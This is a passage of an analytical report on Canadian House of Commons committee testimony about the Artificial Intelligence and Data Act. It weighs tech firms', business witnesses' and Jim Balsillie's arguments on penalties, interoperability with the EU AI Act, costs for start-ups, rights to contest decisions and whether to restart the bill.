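Brian Masse, a New Democratic Party member, answered the firms' complaints about penalties by reading out penalties they had already received. The US Federal Trade Commission had fined Facebook $5 billion over users' control of their personal data. The European Union had fined Amazon almost US$900 million over privacy, and Microsoft had settled an American case about children's privacy for $20 million. He asked whether the same thing had happened to Canadians and whether they had received any money.

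Curran and Craig didn't know and offered to follow up. Foster said she represented Amazon Web Services, not Amazon. Masse then asked Google's Will DeVries about a $5 billion case over tracking people who thought they were browsing privately. DeVries said the case was private litigation and, as far as he knew, had not led to a settlement outside the United States. He added that Google had changed its explanation of private browsing for users everywhere.

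Masse concluded that Canadians used the same products as Americans and Europeans without getting the same compensation. He thought Parliament had to choose between trusting regulators and trusting the companies, and that trusting the companies would leave "a blind spot for Canadian consumers".

This is a good argument for Canadian penalties, since a company has less reason to worry about Canadian users if only foreign authorities can make it pay, but it is a weaker argument for AIDA. Most of his cases concerned privacy, which another part of Bill C-27 covered, and fines go to the government, not to the people harmed. The privacy part of the bill would have let individuals sue in some cases, but AIDA had no equivalent, so it would not have addressed the compensation gap he was concerned about.

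### Interoperability

All four firms wanted AIDA to fit with other countries' rules. They called this interoperability, meaning how far a company that complies with one country's rules can meet another's without separate work. But they meant at least three different things by it.

Foster mostly meant shared technical standards. International bodies were writing standards for designing and using AI systems, and she wanted Canada to refer to them instead of inventing its own. A company could then build one set of tests and use it in many countries. When Perkins asked whether Canada was acting too early, Foster said it could create the framework now and add the standards as they appeared. Patell also wanted AIDA to rely on international standards.

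Craig was more concerned that legal duties in Canada be similar to those in other countries. She said Canada was out of step with the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan. Those jurisdictions also differed from one another, so Canada could not have matched them all. Foster had told the committee that several of Canada's main trading partners preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, while the EU had agreed on a general AI law.

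The minister's amendments brought AIDA's definition of an AI system closer to the OECD's. They also followed the EU in applying duties only once a system was on the market or in use, and in requiring companies to have written procedures for managing risk. *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*, an article on the legal site Mondaq, points out that similar terminology doesn't make two laws compatible. It recommends mutual recognition, where Canada and the EU would each accept proof that a company had complied with the other's law. This would save companies far more work than matching definitions, but AIDA did not provide for it.

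Perkins then asked how Canada could be interoperable with countries that had no AI legislation. Curran's answer was close to an argument for waiting. She said her concern was with the amendments, not the original bill, which was a high-level framework that would have let Canada settle the details later, in line with whatever other countries agreed. The amendments, she said, took positions on questions that governments were still discussing at the G7 and the OECD, and would "box Canada into a regulatory framework" that might end up very different from everybody else's.

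Curran is right that the original bill was easier to align with other countries' rules, but that was because it left so much undecided. A minister could have used the same freedom to write rules unlike any other country's. Her preference was also strange when the other firms were asking for clarity. Craig said that more certainty about how to comply would be of "incredible value". The amendments would also have constrained Canada less than Curran suggested, since the government could still have changed the list of high-impact uses and written most of the details by regulation. The outside assessment of general-purpose systems supports her argument better, because it would have been in the statute.

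Some people wanted Canada to wait longer. Sookman (2024) argued that it should take a "wait-and-see approach" and follow influential trading partners such as the United States and the United Kingdom. When asked whether Parliament needed to act fast, Patell quoted the proverb that people go fast alone but far together.

Masse's earlier exchange with the firms about Canada's proposed 3% tax on digital services gives a reason to be careful about this argument. The firms said they would prefer an internationally agreed tax, and Curran said Meta would be happy to pay more under one. Masse replied that on a visit to Washington he heard that the same companies had been lobbying American senators to oppose Canada's tax, and that the OECD's decision could take another decade. Companies that sincerely prefer a global rule can still benefit from delays in reaching one.

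### Whether AIDA went further than the EU

Craig told the committee that the law firm Osler had compared AIDA with the EU act and found 11 examples where Canada had gone further. She didn't list the examples but offered to submit the comparison, which doesn't appear to be publicly available. A separate Osler publication, *Key features and implications of ISED's sweeping amendments*, describes a December 2023 discussion in which Scassa and two of the firm's partners compared the amendments with rules elsewhere.

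AIDA still went further than the EU act in some areas. Sookman (2023), in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, points to its separate duties for machine learning models and its inclusion of content moderation. AIDA also went further by including criminal offences and by requiring an outside assessment of every general-purpose system, since the EU act has no such general requirement. These differences give Craig's claim some support, though content moderation is a doubtful example because the EU regulates the ranking and moderation systems of very large platforms under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

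Tessono thought the EU's law was stronger, partly because it covered more systems. In testimony on openparliament.ca, she pointed out that it also named unacceptable practices, including social scoring and building facial recognition databases from images scraped off the internet. The amended AIDA had no such list. In her opening statement, she had already told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that AIDA was out of step with the EU because it didn't deal with risks to human rights.

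Craig and Tessono can both be right, because Canada's law could require more of chatbot developers while the other law banned more things. Judging which was stricter overall means counting the places where Canada's law didn't go as far as well as those where it went further. By Tessono's account, the bans would be among the most significant places where it didn't go as far. Canada might have been an easier market for a company selling an emotion recognition system but a harder one for a company launching a general-purpose model.

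How closely AIDA matched the EU's law also depends on which drafts one compares. *Planned Obsolescence*, by CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, compared the bill as introduced with the EU's proposal and argued that Canada should follow Europe and be more prescriptive. Curran took nearly the opposite view of the same text. *The Canadian AIDA and the EU AI Act*, a later journal article, found that the amended AIDA and the final EU act had become "increasingly aligned", though differences remained.

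Curran also told the committee that the EU act was still the subject of much debate and lacked the support of countries like France. But ambassadors from all 27 member states, including France, had approved the text on February 2, five days before she spoke.

### Meta's remark about product launches

Curran's best-known possible threat came when she was asked whether the companies could comply with AIDA. She said Meta had the resources to meet the standard, then added, "Would that mean certain products may not be launched in Canada? Maybe." She named no product, and said all four companies could meet very high thresholds because they had the money. Asked later whether AIDA would help define the companies' obligations, she said Meta would need to think about how to respond if the amendments it disliked became law.

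Meta did not tell the committee that it would withhold products, but members had reason to take the possibility seriously because Meta had already removed news from its platforms in Canada in response to the Online News Act. Curran described this as "a compliance strategy". It shows that Meta was willing to withdraw a service over a Canadian law, but AIDA would have been harder to avoid than the news law because Meta could hardly run Facebook without ranking posts.

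### The EU act after the hearings

Perkins's question about countries without legislation could soon be answered better, because the EU adopted its act in spring 2024 and it entered into force on August 1, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. Under the original timetable, the bans applied from February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, and most other duties, including many of those for high-risk systems, from August 2026.

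The bans started on time, and the European Commission published guidelines on them on February 4, 2025, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Artificial Intelligence Annual Review 2025* (2025). But that November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that would delay the main high-risk duties to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. One of the main reasons was that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

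This supports part of what the firms said. Foster had expected several international standards within months of the hearing, and the EU's experience suggests that a law that depends on standards can be delayed until they are ready. That experience also makes Curran's fear of settling things too early look more reasonable than it did in February 2024.

However, AIDA was already flexible on timing. Cabinet would have chosen when each provision came into force, and the amendments would have let the government set a later deadline for systems already on the market. If the standards were late, the government could have postponed the duties that relied on them without going back to Parliament.

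## Effects on Canadian firms and Jim Balsillie's case for a new bill

Business witnesses made two separate complaints on behalf of Canadian companies. Several said that AIDA would be harder on a Canadian start-up than on Amazon or Google, and might drive companies and investors abroad. That is a reason to make the law clearer or cheaper to follow. Balsillie complained that Canadian policy already let foreign companies profit from Canadian research and public money. His complaint has little to do with compliance costs, and he wanted a tougher law.

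### Vague rules and investment

Gagné told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that if a law leaves its definitions until later, companies will invest elsewhere. AI work is easy to move, and he said many Canadians already trained their models in the United States, beyond the reach of Canadian rules. He wanted companies to be able to work out the cost of complying before they decided whether to invest.

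Bailey made nearly the same argument in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*, saying that vague or overly broad rules would force Canadian AI companies to leave in search of predictability. He offered to share examples but gave none in his opening statement. He did give an example of regulation helping an industry, saying that clear rules in the 1950s fostered Canada's CANDU nuclear reactor, which then sold around the world. But nuclear rules are strict as well as clear, so the example doesn't support lighter regulation.

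Gagné's example of lost investment involved copyright law, which he said stopped companies in Canada from training models on text and images that they could use freely in the United States or Japan. He said Canadian companies were therefore spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training runs in the United States, and he predicted that nobody would build a large machine-learning data centre in Canada. If he was right about the cause, a legal rule can push AI work across a border. But he objected to copyright law because it prohibited something useful, not because it was vague, and AIDA would not have changed that law.

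Harris disagreed about why companies leave. He had lived in Canada nearly all his life but had based the several start-ups he founded in Silicon Valley. He said regulation mattered only at the margins, and that companies left mainly because the world's best investors were in Silicon Valley. A later witness, in testimony published by the House of Commons, put venture funding at US$91.5 billion for American start-ups and US$920 million for Canadian ones. The American figure is about 100 times the Canadian one, while the US population is about eight times Canada's. American firms supplied 80% of the Canadian start-ups' funding.

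These figures support Harris on where founders go, since AI rules that Canada had not yet passed are unlikely to be the main cause of such a large gap. They are weaker evidence about where an existing company trains its models. A company can keep its office in Montreal and rent computers in Virginia, so AIDA could have affected where companies train models even if it had no effect on where people start them.

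Gagné also worried that, because Canada was a small market, foreign developers might not offer their models there if its rules were too expensive to follow. That would hurt every Canadian industry that could have used them. He pointed out that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, was not in Canada. But Canada had no AI law in force at the time, so the cost of complying with one can't explain Anthropic's absence, although the pending bill might have deterred it.

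Quaid disagreed slightly with Gagné about the small market. The United States was also moving towards making developers disclose their test results, and she thought it had the power to make them comply. Castets-Renard added that Canadian companies would face pre-launch checks in other countries anyway, so they should start preparing. Her argument is good for companies that export to Europe, but not for those that sell only in Canada.

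To deal with the problem of vagueness, Hadfield proposed "safe harbours", temporary guidelines on acceptable uses of AI that would protect a company from legal action if it followed them. The government could have issued these while it wrote the regulations. They would have addressed much of what worried Gagné and Bailey without a new bill, although someone would still have had to write the guidelines quickly.

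### The burden on small companies

The four large firms could afford to comply, as Curran admitted, but smaller companies have less money to spare. A C$1 million assessment would take a fifth of the annual revenue of a company with C$5 million, but only 0.0005% for a company with C$200 billion. Gagné described a start-up that was developing a health product and would have to raise extra capital for compliance before it had anything to sell.

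Cohere, a Toronto company that develops large language models, told the committee in its brief that unnecessary regulation falls disproportionately on Canadian start-ups and on small and medium-sized businesses. The Vector Institute's *Bill C-27 is a call to action* reports that some participants in its discussions of the bill wanted the rules adjusted for such companies. In testimony published by the House of Commons, Gonzalo, who has worked with small organizations for more than 30 years, said that uncertainty about regulation paralyzes those that only use AI because they have no legal teams or cybersecurity specialists.

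The claim that AIDA would have burdened small companies more is therefore plausible, but it doesn't justify most of what the large firms requested. Parliament can address that problem by lightening small companies' duties. Removing content moderation from the law, as Meta wanted, would mostly have helped Meta. Cohere had a different interest, since it trains the kind of model that the general-purpose duties covered. It proposed amendments that it called particularly important for developers of such models.

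Suspicion of the large firms can go too far. They asked for a law that would cost less to follow, even though an expensive law can protect big companies from rivals that can't afford to comply.

Bailey was more concerned about the businesses that buy AI than about those that build it. He said Canadian industry was already slow to adopt new technology, and that some companies now hesitated because they didn't want to get into trouble under the coming law. By that account, AIDA can explain only part of the slow adoption. His organization, Scale AI, had funded 15 projects in health care, some of them for scheduling operating rooms or keeping a hospital's lights on, and he feared that the high-impact class for health care would cover them all. Scale AI's purpose is to get businesses to adopt AI, so he had an interest in removing anything that slowed them down.

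### Trust as an export

Before her connection failed, Janssen told the committee that Canada could become the global leader in responsible AI, a title she called "up for grabs". According to openparliament.ca, she also said that AltaML had worked with over a hundred companies on more than 400 uses of AI. Eleven days later she published an article that also uses the phrase "up for grabs" and probably contains much of what she had meant to tell the committee.

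In *Canada's Path to Global Leadership in Responsible AI*, Janssen (2024) argues that AI could become one of Canada's biggest exports if foreign customers trusted it. Canada would need good regulation for this, but its rules would have to match those of the larger economies because the Canadian market is too small to enforce its own. She warns that investors would "dry up" if the rules made it harder to build AI in Canada.

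Her two aims conflict to some extent. If a country's rules match everyone else's, foreign buyers have no more reason to trust its products than anyone else's, unless it enforces the rules better or its companies do more than the law requires. Janssen seems to have been thinking of companies doing more, since she cited a survey in which only 43% of Canadian organizations had frameworks for responsible AI, against 72% in the United States. She also reported that just 35% of Canadian businesses used AI. The two Canadian figures are hard to reconcile unless they describe different groups, because otherwise more organizations would have frameworks for AI than use it.

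The Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group for Canadian technology companies, similarly argued that regulatory uncertainty drives firms away and that a Canadian model of AI regulation could open export markets. Balsillie helped found the Council but did not testify for it, and his case against AIDA focused much more on citizens' rights and democratic process.

Some evidence counts against the idea that regulation creates trust, which then creates demand. A witness told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2026) that organizations in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had increasingly adopted AI without specific legislation. The witness cited the European Union as an example of AI rules failing to produce a "trust premium". This is a fair objection to regulating AI to get more Canadians to use it, but a weaker one to Janssen's export plan,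 since a hospital abroad may be pickier about a foreign supplier than a Canadian office is about a chatbot.

### Balsillie's objections to AIDA

On February 14, 2024, Balsillie told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that AIDA needed "a complete restart" and that ISED should not draft the next version alone. He thought the department had a conflict of interest because it was also investing in AI, and he called AIDA its "regulatory blank cheque".

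He also thought the government had exaggerated the benefits of AI. According to Balsillie, the minister's claim that AI had many benefits for Canadians relied on a single source, Scale AI, and the articles it cited were announcements of newly funded projects. Such announcements don't show whether the projects worked. He contrasted the claimed benefits with harms that researchers had already documented, such as housing discrimination and facial recognition that fails on dark-skinned women.

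Balsillie wanted the government to take AIDA out of Bill C-27 and begin a public consultation supported by independent expert research. He also wanted the AI commissioner to report to Parliament instead of the minister. When Masse asked about this, Balsillie suggested putting the job inside the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, with a larger budget and stronger powers, because AI and personal data are so closely connected. That office already reported to Parliament.

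Other witnesses wanted different institutions. Quaid proposed a specialized agency with permanent experts, modelled on the Competition Bureau. Bailey, according to openparliament.ca, saw the commissioner as a coordinator who would help departments understand AI. He did not want a copy of the Privacy Commissioner, whom he compared to a police officer. Balsillie's plan would have been the quickest way to get an independent enforcer. But some of the risks AIDA covered, such as an unsafe medical system, are not mainly about privacy, so the office would have needed a lot of new expertise.

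### The right to contest a decision

Balsillie also wanted people to have a right to object to AI that affects them and to contest what it does. Telling people that a company has used an algorithm doesn't help them much if they can't challenge the result.

Turnbull thought Bill C-27 already covered this, because it required companies to get express consent before using biometric data and to label AI-generated output. But consent to the use of data is different from a right to challenge a decision. A person might let a bank use her financial records and still want to dispute its refusal of a loan.

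Garon asked whether an ordinary person could afford to challenge an AI model. Balsillie answered that civil society groups could bring cases, as the Canadian Civil Liberties Association had done against the government on other matters, but only if a right to contest existed. Tessono had once contested the use of her own data while working at Princeton and found it exhausting, even with expert knowledge. That was part of her case for outright bans and an active regulator. A right to contest would probably work best alongside such a regulator, because one person's complaint might reveal a fault that affects thousands of others.

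Balsillie wanted Bill C-27 to be at least as strict as Quebec's privacy reform, Law 25. That law already requires a company to tell people when software alone has used their personal information to make a decision about them, and to let them put their case to an employee who can review the decision. Balsillie said the federal bill set a lower standard and would override Quebec's law where the two conflicted. He said companies would move out of Quebec to take advantage, and compared them to polluters crossing a river to the side with easier laws.

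He was right that Quebec had the most to lose from a weak federal law, but he overstated the danger. A stricter provincial law can usually apply alongside a weaker federal one if a company can obey both. A company that moved an office to Ontario would not necessarily escape Quebec's rules if it still had customers in Quebec. The uncertainty could still have been expensive. Quaid warned that without cooperation between Ottawa and the provinces, large companies would fight over jurisdiction in court for years, as they had over environmental law.

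### Patents and domestic firms

Balsillie argued that Canada pays for inventions and then gives them away. His example was Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, whose policy he quoted as "we do not write patents for anything we do, and we publish our research." He said no other country followed this approach, and he blamed Canada's weak productivity on such inattention to ownership.

The later witness who compared venture funding said Ottawa had invested more than $4.4 billion in AI and digital research since 2016, and that foreigners, mostly American and Chinese companies, owned about 75% of the resulting patents and other intellectual property. He concluded that $3.3 billion of public money was supporting foreign economies. That figure is 75% of $4.4 billion, so it assumes that the foreign-owned patents account for 75% of the research's value. It also assumes that Canada gets nothing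 from research when a foreign company owns the patent, though Canada must gain something from training and employing the researchers.

More patents might not solve the problem either. Gagné explained that Canadian researchers often work with foreign companies because only those companies can give them enough computing power. Those researchers have little bargaining power over who owns the results. Cheaper access to computing power in Canada might do more for Canadian ownership than a new patent policy at Mila.

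Little of this depended on AIDA, which was not a law about patents or research funding. Balsillie connected the two subjects when he was asked whom the committee should hear from. He named civil society and "domestic companies that trade globally", whose success would raise Canadian incomes. But the Canadian business people who spoke or wrote to the committee mostly wanted to improve AIDA. Schauer supported its framework, Janssen called it necessary and Cohere sent amendments. Giving such companies more weight would have made the hearings fairer, but it might well have weakened Balsillie's case for a new bill.

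### Whether no law was better than AIDA

Ryan Williams, a Conservative member, asked Balsillie what would happen if AIDA did not pass. "No legislation is better than bad legislation," he replied, though he added that Canada did need to regulate AI, quickly but thoughtfully. He accepted that a comprehensive set of amendments could make AIDA's content acceptable to him. But he still thought the bill would lack legitimacy, because amendments could not replace the consultation the government had skipped, and he expected First Nations to challenge it in court. The committee agreed that day to ask the minister which First Nations he had consulted.

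Quaid had made the opposite case in December. She said that companies would not put the public interest ahead of profit unless a law made them, and that AIDA was imperfect but could be improved. She and Castets-Renard wanted it to go ahead. Harris, who wanted much stricter rules, still called it "significantly better than nothing". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded Mila, had also urged the committee to act quickly, nine days before Balsillie spoke.

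Balsillie described Bengio as a champion of AIDA whose projects ISED funded. The funding is reasonable to mention, but it doesn't show that Bengio was wrong. ISED also funded Scale AI, yet Scale AI's Bailey criticized the bill before the committee.

Bailey agreed with Balsillie that there was time to get the law right. He said there was "no legal vacuum", because existing laws applied to AI as they did to everything else. Castets-Renard thought companies could deploy AI without restriction because no law dealt with it specifically. Both slightly overstated their positions. Laws against discrimination still applied when a company used software to discriminate, but no general Canadian law required companies to test their AI systems for bias before launch, as the amended AIDA would have done.

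Quaid's argument is better overall. Parliament could have fixed the worst parts of AIDA, such as the commissioner's lack of independence, before passing the bill or amended them later. Balsillie's position works only if starting over leads to a better law within a reasonable time. By June 2026, more than two years after he testified, Canada still had no AI-specific law. The loss so far is smaller than this suggests, because Harris had expected AIDA to come into force only in 2026.

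### Existential risk as a distraction

Balsillie said that focusing on threats to humanity's survival was "buying into industry's gaslighting". He thought companies talked about these threats to draw attention away from surveillance, misinformation and unfair markets.

This doesn't describe AIDA very well. The minister's list consisted of present-day uses, and Harris and Hadfield both complained that the bill did too little about catastrophic risk.

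In these hearings, the warnings about world-ending risk came mainly from Harris, academics and a non-profit group, not from the large companies. Bailey, who spoke for the business side of Canadian AI, told members that experts put any such risk perhaps 20 or 30 years away, and urged them not to legislate out of fear. Bailey's argument was more useful than Harris's to a company that wanted to avoid regulation, because Harris's supported a ban on some models.

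Balsillie also accepted some of the facts behind the warnings. He said that large language models were often unpredictable, that nobody could fully explain their behaviour, and that this problem got worse as they grew. Those are reasons to worry about present harms, but Harris cited much the same unpredictability when he asked for limits on the largest models. Balsillie was right that members should not neglect people whom AI was already hurting, and members had limited time, but Castets-Renard took both kinds of risk seriously in a five-minute statement.

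### Canadian policy since the hearings

The government published an AI strategy in June 2026 and has put privacy reform into a new bill, but it has not reintroduced AIDA. This partly matches what Balsillie and Bailey requested. Both had asked for AI and privacy to be separated, but they had also expected a better AI law to follow.

In 2026, two law professors gave the committee reasons to doubt a new bill like AIDA. Scassa did not expect the government to revive AIDA, and Michael Geist, also of the University of Ottawa, argued that it shouldn't. *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities* (Geist, 2026) describes Bill C-27 as a rushed response to pressure to "do something" and largely a copy of a European approach that few other countries have adopted. Geist warned that reviving it under a new name could make Canadian AI less competitive, though he said risk analysis might have a role in future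 rules.

Geist's advice is close to the position of Amazon and Google, which praised the British approach of starting with existing regulators. It overlaps with Balsillie's advice only in rejecting the old bill. Balsillie admired the EU's long consultations and wanted Canada's privacy law to be more like Europe's, so if Canada avoided European-style regulation, he would get the end of AIDA but not the stronger rights he wanted in its place.

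The government has responded more directly to Gagné's request for computing power. Evidence from the Senate of Canada describes a federal strategy, launched in 2024, that set aside $300 million to help small and medium-sized businesses pay for computing, $700 million for private companies, and $1 billion for public supercomputers. The government has since invited Canadian firms to propose large AI data centres, the kind of project Gagné had predicted nobody would build in Canada.

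The public supercomputers had less support in the testimony. Bailey doubted that the government should build them itself and preferred that it help private industry do so. Balsillie wanted Canada to control more of its own computing, but he criticized plans for a new supercomputer and suggested sharing Europe's network instead.

Balsillie's wish to put domestic companies first has had the least success in government purchasing. Research Money's *The Short Report* (2025) says the federal Buy Canadian policy counts the Canadian subsidiaries of foreign companies as Canadian suppliers, so Amazon, Microsoft and Meta get the same preference for federal contracts as Cohere or AltaML. Bidders earn extra points for research, manufacturing and other work done in Canada. This rewards foreign companies for hiring Canadians but does not affect who owns what those employees invent.
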